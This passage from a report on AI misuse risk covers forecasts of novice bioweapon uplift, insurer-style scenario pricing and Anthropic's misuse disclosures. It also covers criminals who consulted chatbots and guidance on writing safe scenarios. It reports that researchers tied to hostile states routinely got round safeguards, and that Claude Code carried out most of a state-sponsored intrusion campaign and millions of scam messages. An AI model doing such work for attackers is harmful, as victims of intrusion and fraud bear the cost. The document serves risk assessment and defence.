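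The agreement on 0.3% is also misleading. A quarter of respondents in the later survey answered 0.005% or less, and a quarter answered 1% or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of 200, far more than the fivefold effect of AI in the earlier study.

Experts also predicted the trial's results poorly. Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 40% and 30%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16% and 8%. One trial with small groups of forecasters is weak evidence about who predicts better in general, but it is a reason for caution about the laboratory success rates in Righetti's model, which draw partly on expert opinion.

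When 65 of these people learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That fivefold uplift only about doubled the median estimate, to 0.7%. If an outbreak could happen only through a single chain of steps, making one step five times as likely would make the outbreak five times as likely. A smaller increase makes sense because the question also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by experts or states, which don't depend on what novices can do.

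### Stories for insurers

Insurers already put prices on disasters that have never happened. As part of the US government's terrorism insurance programme, officials sent insurers a scenario in which a bomb spreads radioactive material in the centre of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time and the wind. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

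*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI. One team writes a detailed story about a catastrophe. Underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, then estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency combines these estimates with data on real events, publishes the result and commissions the next story.

Expected loss is frequency times severity. In an invented example, if underwriters expect an event once in 200 years and an average loss of $40 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. If the event had never happened, an analyst who counted only past events would put the expected loss at zero. Carpenter and colleagues call this mistake the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet, because it assumes that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

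Under this sensible proposal, storytellers only have to describe what might go wrong, and other people judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to stay independent, partly because anxious storytellers or underwriters could exaggerate a danger. They also want stories to include what might prevent or limit the disaster, which most opening scenarios leave out.

But the Atlanta exercise is a precedent only for estimating losses. Insurers were asked what the bomb would cost, which they could estimate because they know which buildings and workers they cover, but not how likely it was. Underwriters have no comparable records for AI-assisted attacks, so their estimates of frequency could vary as much as the experts' did.

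Detailed scenarios are also hard to assign probabilities to. The chance of a bomb at one particular corner at 11 o'clock on one particular Tuesday is practically zero, so underwriters have to estimate the chance of all the attacks the scenario represents, and they might disagree about which attacks those are. If two scenarios represent some of the same attacks, adding their losses counts those attacks twice.

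Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but at first assume that these average out to zero. Experiments on the conjunction fallacy suggest that vivid stories might instead push most estimates upwards. They later consider what happens when underwriters are too anxious, but more rounds of stories won't correct an error that everyone shares.

### Too few attacks to learn from

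The most serious objection to all these numbers is that biological attacks are extremely rare. Righetti cites a count that found terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people from 1970 to 2019. None of the attacks started an epidemic. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* argues that if biological weapons were easy to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded. Attacks by terrorists and cults have so far used basic methods, as when a cult contaminated salad bars with salmonella.

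That record is good evidence against very high estimates. If the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack had been 5%, the chance of 50 years without one would have been only 8%. But it can't be used to distinguish between the lower figures in these models, since the chance of 50 years without an epidemic is 93% if the yearly risk is 0.15% and 61% if it is 1%. The record also predates capable chatbots.

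The records are also incomplete. Police may keep a foiled plot secret, and people who give up early may never be noticed. For the poison ricin, Righetti counted about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told him that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it, at least 30 times the public rate. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, forecasters in an earlier tournament also disagreed about most base rates, because they doubted the statistics and couldn't agree on which years to count.

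*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* advises against expecting a quantitative answer. It recommends listing known concerns and having experts rate how much each AI tool adds to them. This avoids false precision but can hide disagreements. Two experts might both call a risk low when one means 0.005% a year and the other means 1%.

Righetti accepts that the uncertainty is large and that some of it may never go away, but argues that people who make decisions about AI already rely on assumptions about how many attackers there are and how often they would succeed. A simple model makes those assumptions explicit, so that others can dispute them. He also put a version online where anyone can enter their own numbers.

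This is a good defence of building the model, though it doesn't make 1.0% a reliable estimate. Some of the model's comparisons are more reliable than that number. If Righetti has overestimated everyone's willingness to attack by a factor of ten, the yearly chance of an epidemic falls from about 1% to 0.1%, but AI still makes one about seven times as likely. A government could use that ratio to judge whether AI makes matters much worse, provided it accepts the assumptions about what AI would change. To decide whether a burdensome restriction is justified, it would also need the absolute number, which depends on the inputs with the least evidence.

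## Records of real misuse

Few people have attempted an attack, so researchers who build risk models have to guess who would. Records of real AI misuse provide some evidence, and the people in them look very different from the hypothetical novice with a pandemic virus. In biology, the published cases involve professional scientists, and nobody has shown that they meant any harm. In computer crime, the attackers range from state spies to lone individuals, and parts of the scenarios that researchers wrote in 2018 have come true.

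### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "in ways that could support biological weapons development". As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published such evidence before.

All five cases involved working scientists, several of them in state-supported research. Anthropic withheld the names of people, institutions and countries, and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

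| Subject of the research | What Claude did | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Filters blocked requests for help with a grant application. Claude later helped edit research documents. | Vaccines and treatments |
| Bird flu and how it adapts to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text over several weeks | Earlier warning of dangerous natural strains |
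| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Better understanding of how to weaken these viruses |
| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and software for designing similar molecules | Painkillers and antidepressants |
| Toxins and a protein from a dangerous virus | Helped redesign them on a computer and write progress reports | Medical treatments |

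In the bird flu case, Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical, because its filters had confined the researcher to its weakest models. It didn't give a similar estimate for the other four cases. Using AI to draft a grant application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of time, but someone with access to a high-containment laboratory could presumably have written one without it.

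These scientists already have the training, funding and equipment that a novice lacks, so they are much closer to the well-resourced team in Anthropic's threshold for new weapons. Anthropic had designed its biological filters mainly to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so the filters did little to impede the work on venoms and toxins. The company concluded that a filter can't reliably separate helpful from harmful work at this level, and that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has reason to trust.

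Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity connected with what it calls "adversarial state institutions". It found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic didn't say how many.

Neither the sweep nor the five cases can show how many novices are trying. The sweep covered state institutions, where one would expect professional scientists. Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were "the most notable and novel", and said they "aren't typical misuse". A novice who asked for a virus and got a refusal would probably not have been included.

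### Weapons research or ordinary science?

Anthropic argues that people who openly state a harmful purpose are usually unsophisticated, while more capable attackers present their work as medicine. Some scientists may not know the purpose of their own research. Most of the thousands who worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

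An honest vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher with a cover story could have identical conversations with Claude, so Anthropic also considered the researchers' institutions and their efforts to hide who or where they were. The chikungunya application, for instance, described the researchers as civilians but proposed doing the work at a military institute.

Outside experts thought these signs were weak. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who pointed out that the United States military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. The pathogens in the report are current health threats in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. Koblentz said it was "not possible to determine what, if any, relationship" the research had to a state weapons programme.

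He accepted that secrecy can be a sign of such a programme, but scientists may also hide their location because they want the best tools for their careers. A second expert, who asked to remain anonymous, thought the people in these cases could be legitimate researchers seeking the same help their American and European colleagues get.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why hiding is weak evidence. Suppose that 1,000 biologists work in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and that ten of them work on weapons. All ten hide their location to use it. So do 490 of the others, since they can't use it otherwise. Among the 500 who hide, the share working on weapons is:

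10 / 500 = 2%

The share among all 1,000 is 1%, so hiding doubles the probability. Even so, 98% of those who hide are doing ordinary research. To learn more, Koblentz would look at a researcher's publications, funding and institution, and at other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. Outsiders can't do that without the details Anthropic withheld.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but was worried that doing so was voluntary, a concern that applies whatever the scientists intended. No US government policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks to national security.

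Some accounts of the report went further than the evidence. Gounder writes that the orthopoxvirus researcher wanted to alter the viruses to better evade the immune system. Anthropic describes nearly the reverse, an application with an "explicit focus on attenuation" (making a virus weaker). Combs's headline, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, attributes the claim of weapons research to Anthropic, which had written only that the uses "could support" it. Anthropic itself gave the bird flu case a heading about a programme "engineering" a dangerous virus, although all its evidence pointed to a plan in its very early stages.

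Anthropic took the cases as evidence that researchers connected with hostile states do significant dual-use work and routinely get round its restrictions, but not that biological threats with help from Claude were imminent. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) also reports this. Citing Anthropic's report to show that people are already making biological weapons with chatbots goes well beyond what the company concluded.

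The company also had reasons to care how the public received the report. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that Anthropic was planning to go public that autumn and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety two days earlier. Combs quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic was publishing "more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is reasonable for the biological cases, but a company that only wanted to look good would have had little reason to reveal that its model had drafted a grant application for a foreign laboratory working with live orthopoxviruses.

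### Why focus on a lone novice?

Seven months before Anthropic's report, two biosecurity specialists argued in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) that AI companies were too preoccupied with the "lone wolf virus terrorist". Rebecca Hersman used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson works at a British think tank. They welcome the attention to pandemics but think it has left states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

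Hersman and Nelson also argue that tests about pandemic viruses can't replace tests about other weapons, such as sarin. Some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but not whether the same models could help with a chemical attack or a homemade bomb. These attacks could still kill many people, and Hersman and Nelson think they are more likely.

Their article nevertheless opens with the scenario they criticise. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a government building beside the White House. He said they contained ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and that a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration was effective, but Casagrande is a scientist and he had not assembled the ingredients.

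Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Hersman and Nelson with interest but is more sceptical than they are. He doubts that an angry loner with a high-school education could handle a dangerous agent safely, spread it effectively and keep quiet about the plan. He thinks AI might help someone grow and store a pathogen, but not help much with getting the right strain or dispersing it. He also asks why such a person wouldn't buy a rifle instead, the same test Gilmer and colleagues applied to the stop sign.

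Mauroni doesn't think states need AI either, because they could use pathogens they already know. He challenges people who warn about AI bioweapons to name a terrorist group that wants to make one. Anthropic's later report names no such group, but it shows scientists in state-supported programmes using AI for dual-use biology.

Severity is one of two main reasons to keep the novice as the central case. If an epidemic would kill a million people and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people, so it would take about 77 such attacks every year to match that toll. Righetti, who modelled the novice case, calls it "just one narrow AI biological misuse pathway" and wants separate analyses of anthrax and state programmes. A researcher can therefore concentrate on the novice and still think that other attackers matter.

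National security experts seem to share this concern about severity. Bettelheim and Owens describe an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 such experts. Their top concern was biology that could cause a pandemic, rather than chemical attacks, and 70% thought AI already made developing a biological weapon meaningfully more likely or would do so within two to three years. They saw the chief threat as lower barriers for both less-skilled attackers and states. These are opinions, and many of the respondents may have had the same scenarios in mind.

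The other reason is that a chatbot's refusal may stop a novice who needs its instructions, while a state can turn to its own scientists. Anthropic's filters reflect this reasoning.

Both reasons have limits. The severity calculation depends on the 0.1% chance, which nobody can measure. If the true chance is 100 times lower, the expected toll is ten deaths a year, and a single Tokyo-sized attack each year would kill more people. Anthropic also banned the scientists' accounts and planned closer checks on users, so it can do something about misuse by professionals.

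Anthropic's report supports Hersman and Nelson most clearly on conventional weapons. It describes six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Most of the people involved were connected to a weapons programme or the defence industry. In the Yemeni case, a group used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. In the four weapons-design cases, the people already had the expertise and access to the hardware, so AI sped up existing projects.

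The criticism about chemical weapons is only partly right. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't ignored them, since both companies' thresholds cover chemical as well as biological weapons. But chemical weapons aren't among the seven categories in Anthropic's report, and readers can't tell whether the company found no cases, looked less closely or decided not to publish what it found.

### The cyberattacks that came true

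When Brundage and colleagues wrote their four stories in 2018, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described what the company believed was the first large cyberattack carried out without substantial human involvement.

Attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic had high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign, but AI did 80–90% of the work. It looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data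 by intelligence value.

The AI also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret. The company first announced that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

A state-sponsored group already has experience, and Anthropic wrote only that less experienced groups "can now potentially" carry out such attacks. By September 2026 it had found examples: a politically motivated hacker, various criminals and a state spy, each of whom had kept up attacks on several victims. Anthropic thinks these attacks would have taken many skilled people a year earlier, but nobody has run a controlled trial to test this.

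The following table compares the 2018 stories with the closest cases in Anthropic's 2026 report.

| Story from 2018 | A similar case | How the case differs |
|---|---|---|
| AI works out what will tempt Jackie to open a harmful file. | Spies whom Anthropic links to Russia used AI to gather public information on targets and run deceptive email campaigns. | They wanted government and military secrets, not control of a robot. |
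| Criminals use AI to find security holes and make tens of millions of people pay. | Criminals used AI to break into companies, then threatened to publish stolen data unless they were paid. | The victims were organisations, and no program spread by itself across millions of devices. |
| A cleaning robot recognises a minister and explodes. | A Russia-based team used Claude to build software for attack drones that could select human targets. | The team tested the software in simulation and on circuit boards. There is no report of an attack. |
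| A government system flags Avinash as a likely troublemaker. | A user with likely links to China's military asked an AI model whether a person on surveillance video was behaving abnormally. | Nobody knows whether the answer led to any action. |

The first two stories were right about the methods. But in Jackie's story a human freelancer writes the attack, while the spies in 2026 used AI for that too, and for rebuilding their malicious software when security products detected it. The ransomware story was much more accurate about AI's role than about the scale of the damage. The real damage was still serious, and the thefts at one technology provider included millions of payment card records.

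Fraud has also grown in the way researchers expected. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake characters on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, the characters talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude sent about 2.36 million messages, or more than 90 per person. Claude let the studio send far more messages than a human scammer could, though the studio still hired real people for video calls.

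*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users used AI to prepare for attacks. Of the 832, 560 (67%) sought help with malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used AI to move between computers inside a network they had broken into.

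The study gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28), which suggests people don't need much skill to do worrying things with AI.

To calculate the score, Guru and colleagues add up points for the threat the person poses, the AI's contribution and the actual or possible impact, whereas Righetti multiplies inputs. Their score therefore doesn't measure expected damage, and someone who creates dangerous software by accident can still get a high one. The scores help a company decide which users to investigate, but the researchers state that they don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

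They also acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They chose these 832 accounts from a larger group of banned accounts because they had enough detail about them. If investigators learned more about the most active attackers as the year went on, the share of accounts with high scores could rise even if attackers as a whole didn't change.

Cyberattacks are easier to confirm than weapons research because they have victims and other companies may see the same attackers. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft published its own account of a method that the Russian-linked spies had used to infect hotel guests' devices. The biological cases have no victims and no comparable outside record. Cyberattackers also don't need a laboratory or living materials, and they can find out almost at once whether a step has worked. These differences may explain why AI has already helped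 them so much, and they make the attackers' success poor evidence that novices will soon succeed in biology.

### Attackers who asked chatbots for advice

Police and court records describe people who asked ordinary chatbots about explosives or drugs before hurting someone. None of the cases below involved a pandemic virus or a nerve agent, and investigators seldom established how much the chatbots' answers helped.

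On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. Police told Fortune (2025) that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The Nightly's *Tesla Cybertruck bomber reportedly used generative AI including ChatGPT* quotes the local sheriff as saying this was the first US case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone "build a particular device".

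Livelsberger served in the US Army's special forces, so he was not a novice. A search engine could have answered at least his question about fireworks. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reports that experts disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was a reason for concern.

In May 2025 a bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed one person and injured four. iNFOnews.ca's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* reports that the bomber, Guy Bartkus, had asked an AI chat application how to create the most powerful blast. A human accomplice may have mattered more. Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park paid for and shipped large quantities of an explosive ingredient, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*.

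The chatbot's answers may have contributed even less in a murder case in Seoul. Kim So-young gave three men drinks containing sedatives, and two of them died. She had asked ChatGPT beforehand whether mixing sleeping pills with alcohol was dangerous, and police told Financial News (2026) that she "received answers". Drug packaging commonly warns against mixing the two. Investigators found that she changed the drink after her first victim recovered, so she had also learned from experience.

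Her questions mattered more as evidence against her. Police first arrested her for causing injury that led to death, but Fortune (2026) reports that they changed the charge to murder after finding the conversations. In August 2026 the court sentenced her to life in prison, citing her earlier knowledge of the danger as one sign of intent (Financial News' *Kim So-young Sentenced to Life Imprisonment in Drug-Linked Serial Murder Case* (2026)).

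AI incident databases can make AI's role in such crimes look larger than investigators have shown. In the OECD's database, *South Korean Woman Used ChatGPT to Plan Fatal Drug Poisonings* (2026) calls the chatbot's answers "instrumental" in planning the Seoul killings. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, and the police evidence shows only that Kim asked questions and got replies. In the Palm Springs case, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1104* attributes the chatbot questions to both men, while the news report on the criminal complaint attributes them to Bartkus. A researcher who counted these entries as attacks that AI made possible would be assuming that the chatbots increased the attackers' ability to carry them out.

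An Ohio man mailed threatening letters to public officials, some containing a white powder that he presented as poison (The Washington Times, 2026). According to the US Department of Justice, he told ChatGPT about the letters and asked what sentence he might get. There is no sign that ChatGPT helped him make the threats.

Two reports from November 2026 are harder to assess. XL93's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which a man from Charlotte alleges that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him. No court has yet confirmed this. Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026) covers a man who made an explosive device and, a court heard, received encouragement from AI. Even when a chatbot provides no useful information, its encouragement may affect whether someone goes ahead.

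### Attacks missing from the records

Police usually learn about attackers' conversations with AI models only after they have identified a suspect and searched a phone or computer. A company can monitor its own service but not its competitors'. If someone runs an open model privately, no company sees the conversation, and an attacker who deletes the files may leave nothing for the police either. Careful attackers are therefore less likely to appear in these records.

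Records can also exaggerate AI's effect. Suppose 100 poisoners a year look up a drug before using it. At first, five of them ask a chatbot and the rest use a search engine. A few years later, 50 ask a chatbot. Cases involving AI have risen tenfold, but the number of poisonings hasn't changed.

Investigators could learn more by comparing what a chatbot told an attacker with what a simple web search would have found, and then checking whether the attacker used any of the extra information. Police already have the conversations in several of these cases, so this would be much cheaper than a laboratory trial.

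## Ways to write a scenario that is realistic and safe to publish

Researchers will keep writing hypothetical scenarios because records of real misuse are too incomplete to replace them. The difficulty is deciding how much detail to include. A chemist cannot check a bare claim that a novice could make a weapon, but can judge whether a chemistry graduate could make one with a rented laboratory, $20,000 and three months.

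Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing while making the event it describes less probable, as experiments on the conjunction fallacy showed. The detail may also help a real attacker.

Readers and attackers mostly want different details. Readers need to know who the attacker is, what resources they have and what they could do without AI. A real attacker already knows these things and would rather learn which substance to choose and how to make it. An author can therefore describe the attacker precisely while leaving the method vague. This doesn't always work, because some details, such as which suppliers fail to check their customers, would interest both a health official and a terrorist.

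### Information hazards

The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Four of his types apply to misuse scenarios:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.
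- An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that is already public. An attacker has countless ways to do harm, and a paper that singles out the most effective ones shortens the search.
- An evocation hazard comes from the way an author presents something. A vivid description can have psychological effects that a dry account of the same event wouldn't.

It is easy to leave dangerous data out of an opening paragraph, but harder to avoid the attention hazard, because a motivating example is meant to draw attention to a danger. Bostrom warned that a public focus on defending against viruses could suggest to an enemy that viruses are a better weapon than explosives. He also thought it was a mistake to assume that an idea can do no further harm once it is public.

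The scenario of a novice misusing a chatbot has appeared in so many papers, policies and news stories that another brief mention probably adds little risk. Ranking ten possible attacks by ease would add much more.

Secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An author who says they removed the most dangerous step may likewise arouse more curiosity than one whose scenario needed no such notice.

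Bostrom set out to list these hazards, not to measure how common or serious they are. His list can help an author notice a hazard, but not decide whether the hazard outweighs the benefits of publishing.

### Describing the attacker and the alternatives to AI

Kapoor and colleagues' marginal-risk framework is a good checklist of the details readers need. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security, and in early 2024 they tried it on software that searches other programs for security flaws.

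| Step | Their answer for automated searches for flaws |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individual hackers, small groups or state-sponsored attackers look for flaws to exploit. |
| Describe the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. |
| Describe the existing defences | Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, and some companies pay outsiders to report them. |
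| Give evidence of marginal risk | They knew of no case in which attackers had succeeded with open models. |
| Consider how easily society could defend itself | Language models can help defenders too, for example by testing more of a program's code. |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools, and will invest in using them. |

The fourth answer soon went out of date, but anyone who reads the last row can see which assumption to check again.

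Researchers can also use the framework to find what a scenario lacks. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to the hackathon paper by Gopal and colleagues, they found that the paper did not address four of the six steps: the existing risk, the evidence of marginal risk, the ease of defence and the uncertainties.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a shorter checklist, which the lab developed with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. A scenario combines a deployment environment (where and how people use the model), a threat source (who or what causes the harm) and an enabling capability (what the model contributes). The environment matters because the same novice can do different things with a company's filtered chatbot than with a downloaded model. None of the three covers what the attacker could do without AI, so an author should add that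 comparison.

The laboratory calls unacceptable outcomes "red lines" and the threat scenarios that could lead to them "yellow lines". It tested 18 models available by July 2025, using questions about dangerous knowledge and about faults in laboratory procedures. It could not rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry, but said any further claim would require "detailed threat modeling and in-depth assessment". An author who uses a checklist to organise a scenario still has to find the evidence for it.

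The main drawback of this method is its length. Six steps won't fit into an opening paragraph, so an author may have to describe the attacker and the baseline there and put the rest in an appendix. Some steps also involve describing weak defences, which is safer to do in general terms.

### Using more than one scenario

A single scenario can give a misleading impression of AI misuse as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about software flaws and sexual images made without consent, so someone who read only one of these analyses could easily have misjudged the other topic.

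Different outcomes for the same attacker are useful too, including dull ones. The novice's story could end in at least four ways:

1. The novice loses interest after two weeks.
2. The chatbot gives bad advice, and the novice follows it without noticing.
3. A supplier becomes suspicious and calls the police.
4. The novice succeeds.

Writing the first three makes an author notice how much they are assuming in the fourth. It also follows the advice to describe failure in as much detail as success.

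A long list of successful attacks gives real attackers more ideas, and it may raise readers' estimate of the total risk, much as a longer list of illnesses did for the Stanford doctors. Readers may also infer the odds from the number of versions, so an author who describes three failures and one success should make clear that this doesn't mean a quarter of attackers succeed.

### Replacing or withholding dangerous details

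An author can replace a dangerous detail with a harmless one that raises the same question. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). They published more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security after filtering out sensitive material, so researchers can test models on related knowledge without circulating instructions for a weapon.

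A proxy only partly measures the real danger because it leaves out the most sensitive material. A high score shows that a model can give accurate information about the surrounding subject, but not that it could help with the most dangerous steps. Laboratory trials that use harmless tasks have the same problem. An author who uses a proxy should explain which steps it leaves out and whether it is easier or harder than the real task.

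Sometimes it is better to leave a detail out altogether. For the five biology cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries, specific agents and research techniques, saying that identifying the scientists or their laboratories could put them in danger. It still named some viruses, such as chikungunya, so readers could tell roughly what the research was about.

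Anthropic did publish some of the aliases, web addresses and malware names used by hackers and fraudsters, which other companies can use to recognise the same attackers. In the dating-app case, it gave some details only to Apple and Google, whose app stores the scammers were trying to deceive. A sensible way for an author to decide what to publish is to ask, for each detail, who could use it to prevent harm and whether those people could receive it privately.

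When an author withholds details, outsiders such as the biodefence scholar Koblentz can't check the claim. Vagueness can also look suspicious. In one of the five cases, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports, and Anthropic mentioned this among its concerns. An author can avoid some of this suspicion by stating what kind of detail is missing and why, without emphasizing how useful it would be to an attacker.

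### Labels and degrees of confidence

If only a heading or an introduction labels a scenario as hypothetical, the label is easily lost when somebody copies just the page with the scenario on it. This could happen with the assassination story by Brundage and colleagues. It is safer to put the label in the sentence itself, as in "a hypothetical graduate asks a chatbot for help".

Authors should also separate what they know from what they suspect. Anthropic did this well when it described a Russia-based team that was building software for attack drones. It described the code and tests it had seen, gave its judgement that the team were freelancers and not a state body, and said it "cannot verify" the team's claims of government funding. This lets readers reject the judgement and still accept the observations.

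Qualifications such as "might" and "predicted" take few words, but they often disappear when a scenario is retold. Journalists, for example, soon dropped "predicted" from the story of the 40,000 toxic molecules. Even when qualifications survive, they don't always have much effect, since people frightened by an outcome may pay little attention to its probability. Describing the outcome more calmly may therefore help more than adding another qualification.

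### Asking experts to check the scenario

Experts can find mistakes that an author would miss. Reviewers of Righetti's risk model pointed out that novices who could make a virus would probably be better than most at overcoming the other obstacles too.

Expertise in one part of a scenario doesn't carry over to the rest. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the Active Site trial, although they knew the laboratory work best. For the novice scenario, an author might ask a virologist to check the laboratory steps, someone who studies terrorism to check the attacker's behaviour, and someone who tests AI models to check what the chatbot could contribute. It would help if one of them doubted the scenario from the start.

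Review takes time, and every reviewer who sees a dangerous detail is one more person who could leak it. A reviewer judging only the attacker's motives doesn't need to see the technical details.

### What the EU's code of practice requires

The European Union has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says companies can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

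The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, contains the requirements for scenarios. It covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who drafted it assumed it would apply to five to 15 companies. Those companies must consider at least four large-scale risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

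For each risk, the code requires a company to write "appropriate" scenarios, in an appropriate number and level of detail. Its glossary defines a scenario only as one in which the risk "might materialise". The code doesn't explicitly require a comparison without AI or a version in which the attacker fails. A company could argue that it had complied whether it wrote one paragraph or fifty pages.

The later steps are more demanding, because the company has to use its scenarios:

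1. It gathers background information, for example from incident records, forecasts or panels of experts.
2. It works out the pathways by which the model could lead to harm.
3. It tests the model. The testers must be at least as good at getting results from it as the attackers in the scenario.
4. It estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words such as "unlikely".
5. It reports the results to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, and explains its assumptions about how people would use the model.

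The third step gives a company a practical reason to describe its attackers carefully, since their skills help set the minimum standard for the tests. The fourth step requires an estimate of likelihood, which Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet does not, although people can use a word like "unlikely" to mean very different probabilities.

### How companies' published scenarios scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) rated the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

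Meta scored highest on risk modelling, the part that covers scenarios, with 41%, and xAI came second with 31%. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or pathways to harm. In one of Meta's scenarios, AI breaks into a well-protected company's network without human help, quickly or for much less than criminals would charge. xAI divided the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps.

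No company had published a probability or severity score for its scenarios. Cohere came closest. It rated the likelihood and severity of various harms in words but hadn't connected the ratings to descriptions of how the harms would happen. Companies had also done little to look for unfamiliar dangers. Most policies covered two to four kinds of risk, and companies seldom explained why they left out others.

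A company can describe a threat clearly and still commit to very little in response. xAI came second for risk modelling but last, with 5%, for "risk treatment", which covers safeguards and monitoring.

Stelling and colleagues rated only what companies had promised in these policies, so a company with excellent but unpublished scenarios would score as badly as one that had never written any. They defend this by arguing that companies should publish such commitments so that outsiders can hold them to account. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write G42's policy, which came third overall. Some policies have changed since the ratings. For example, they rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

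### How outsiders can check what authors withhold

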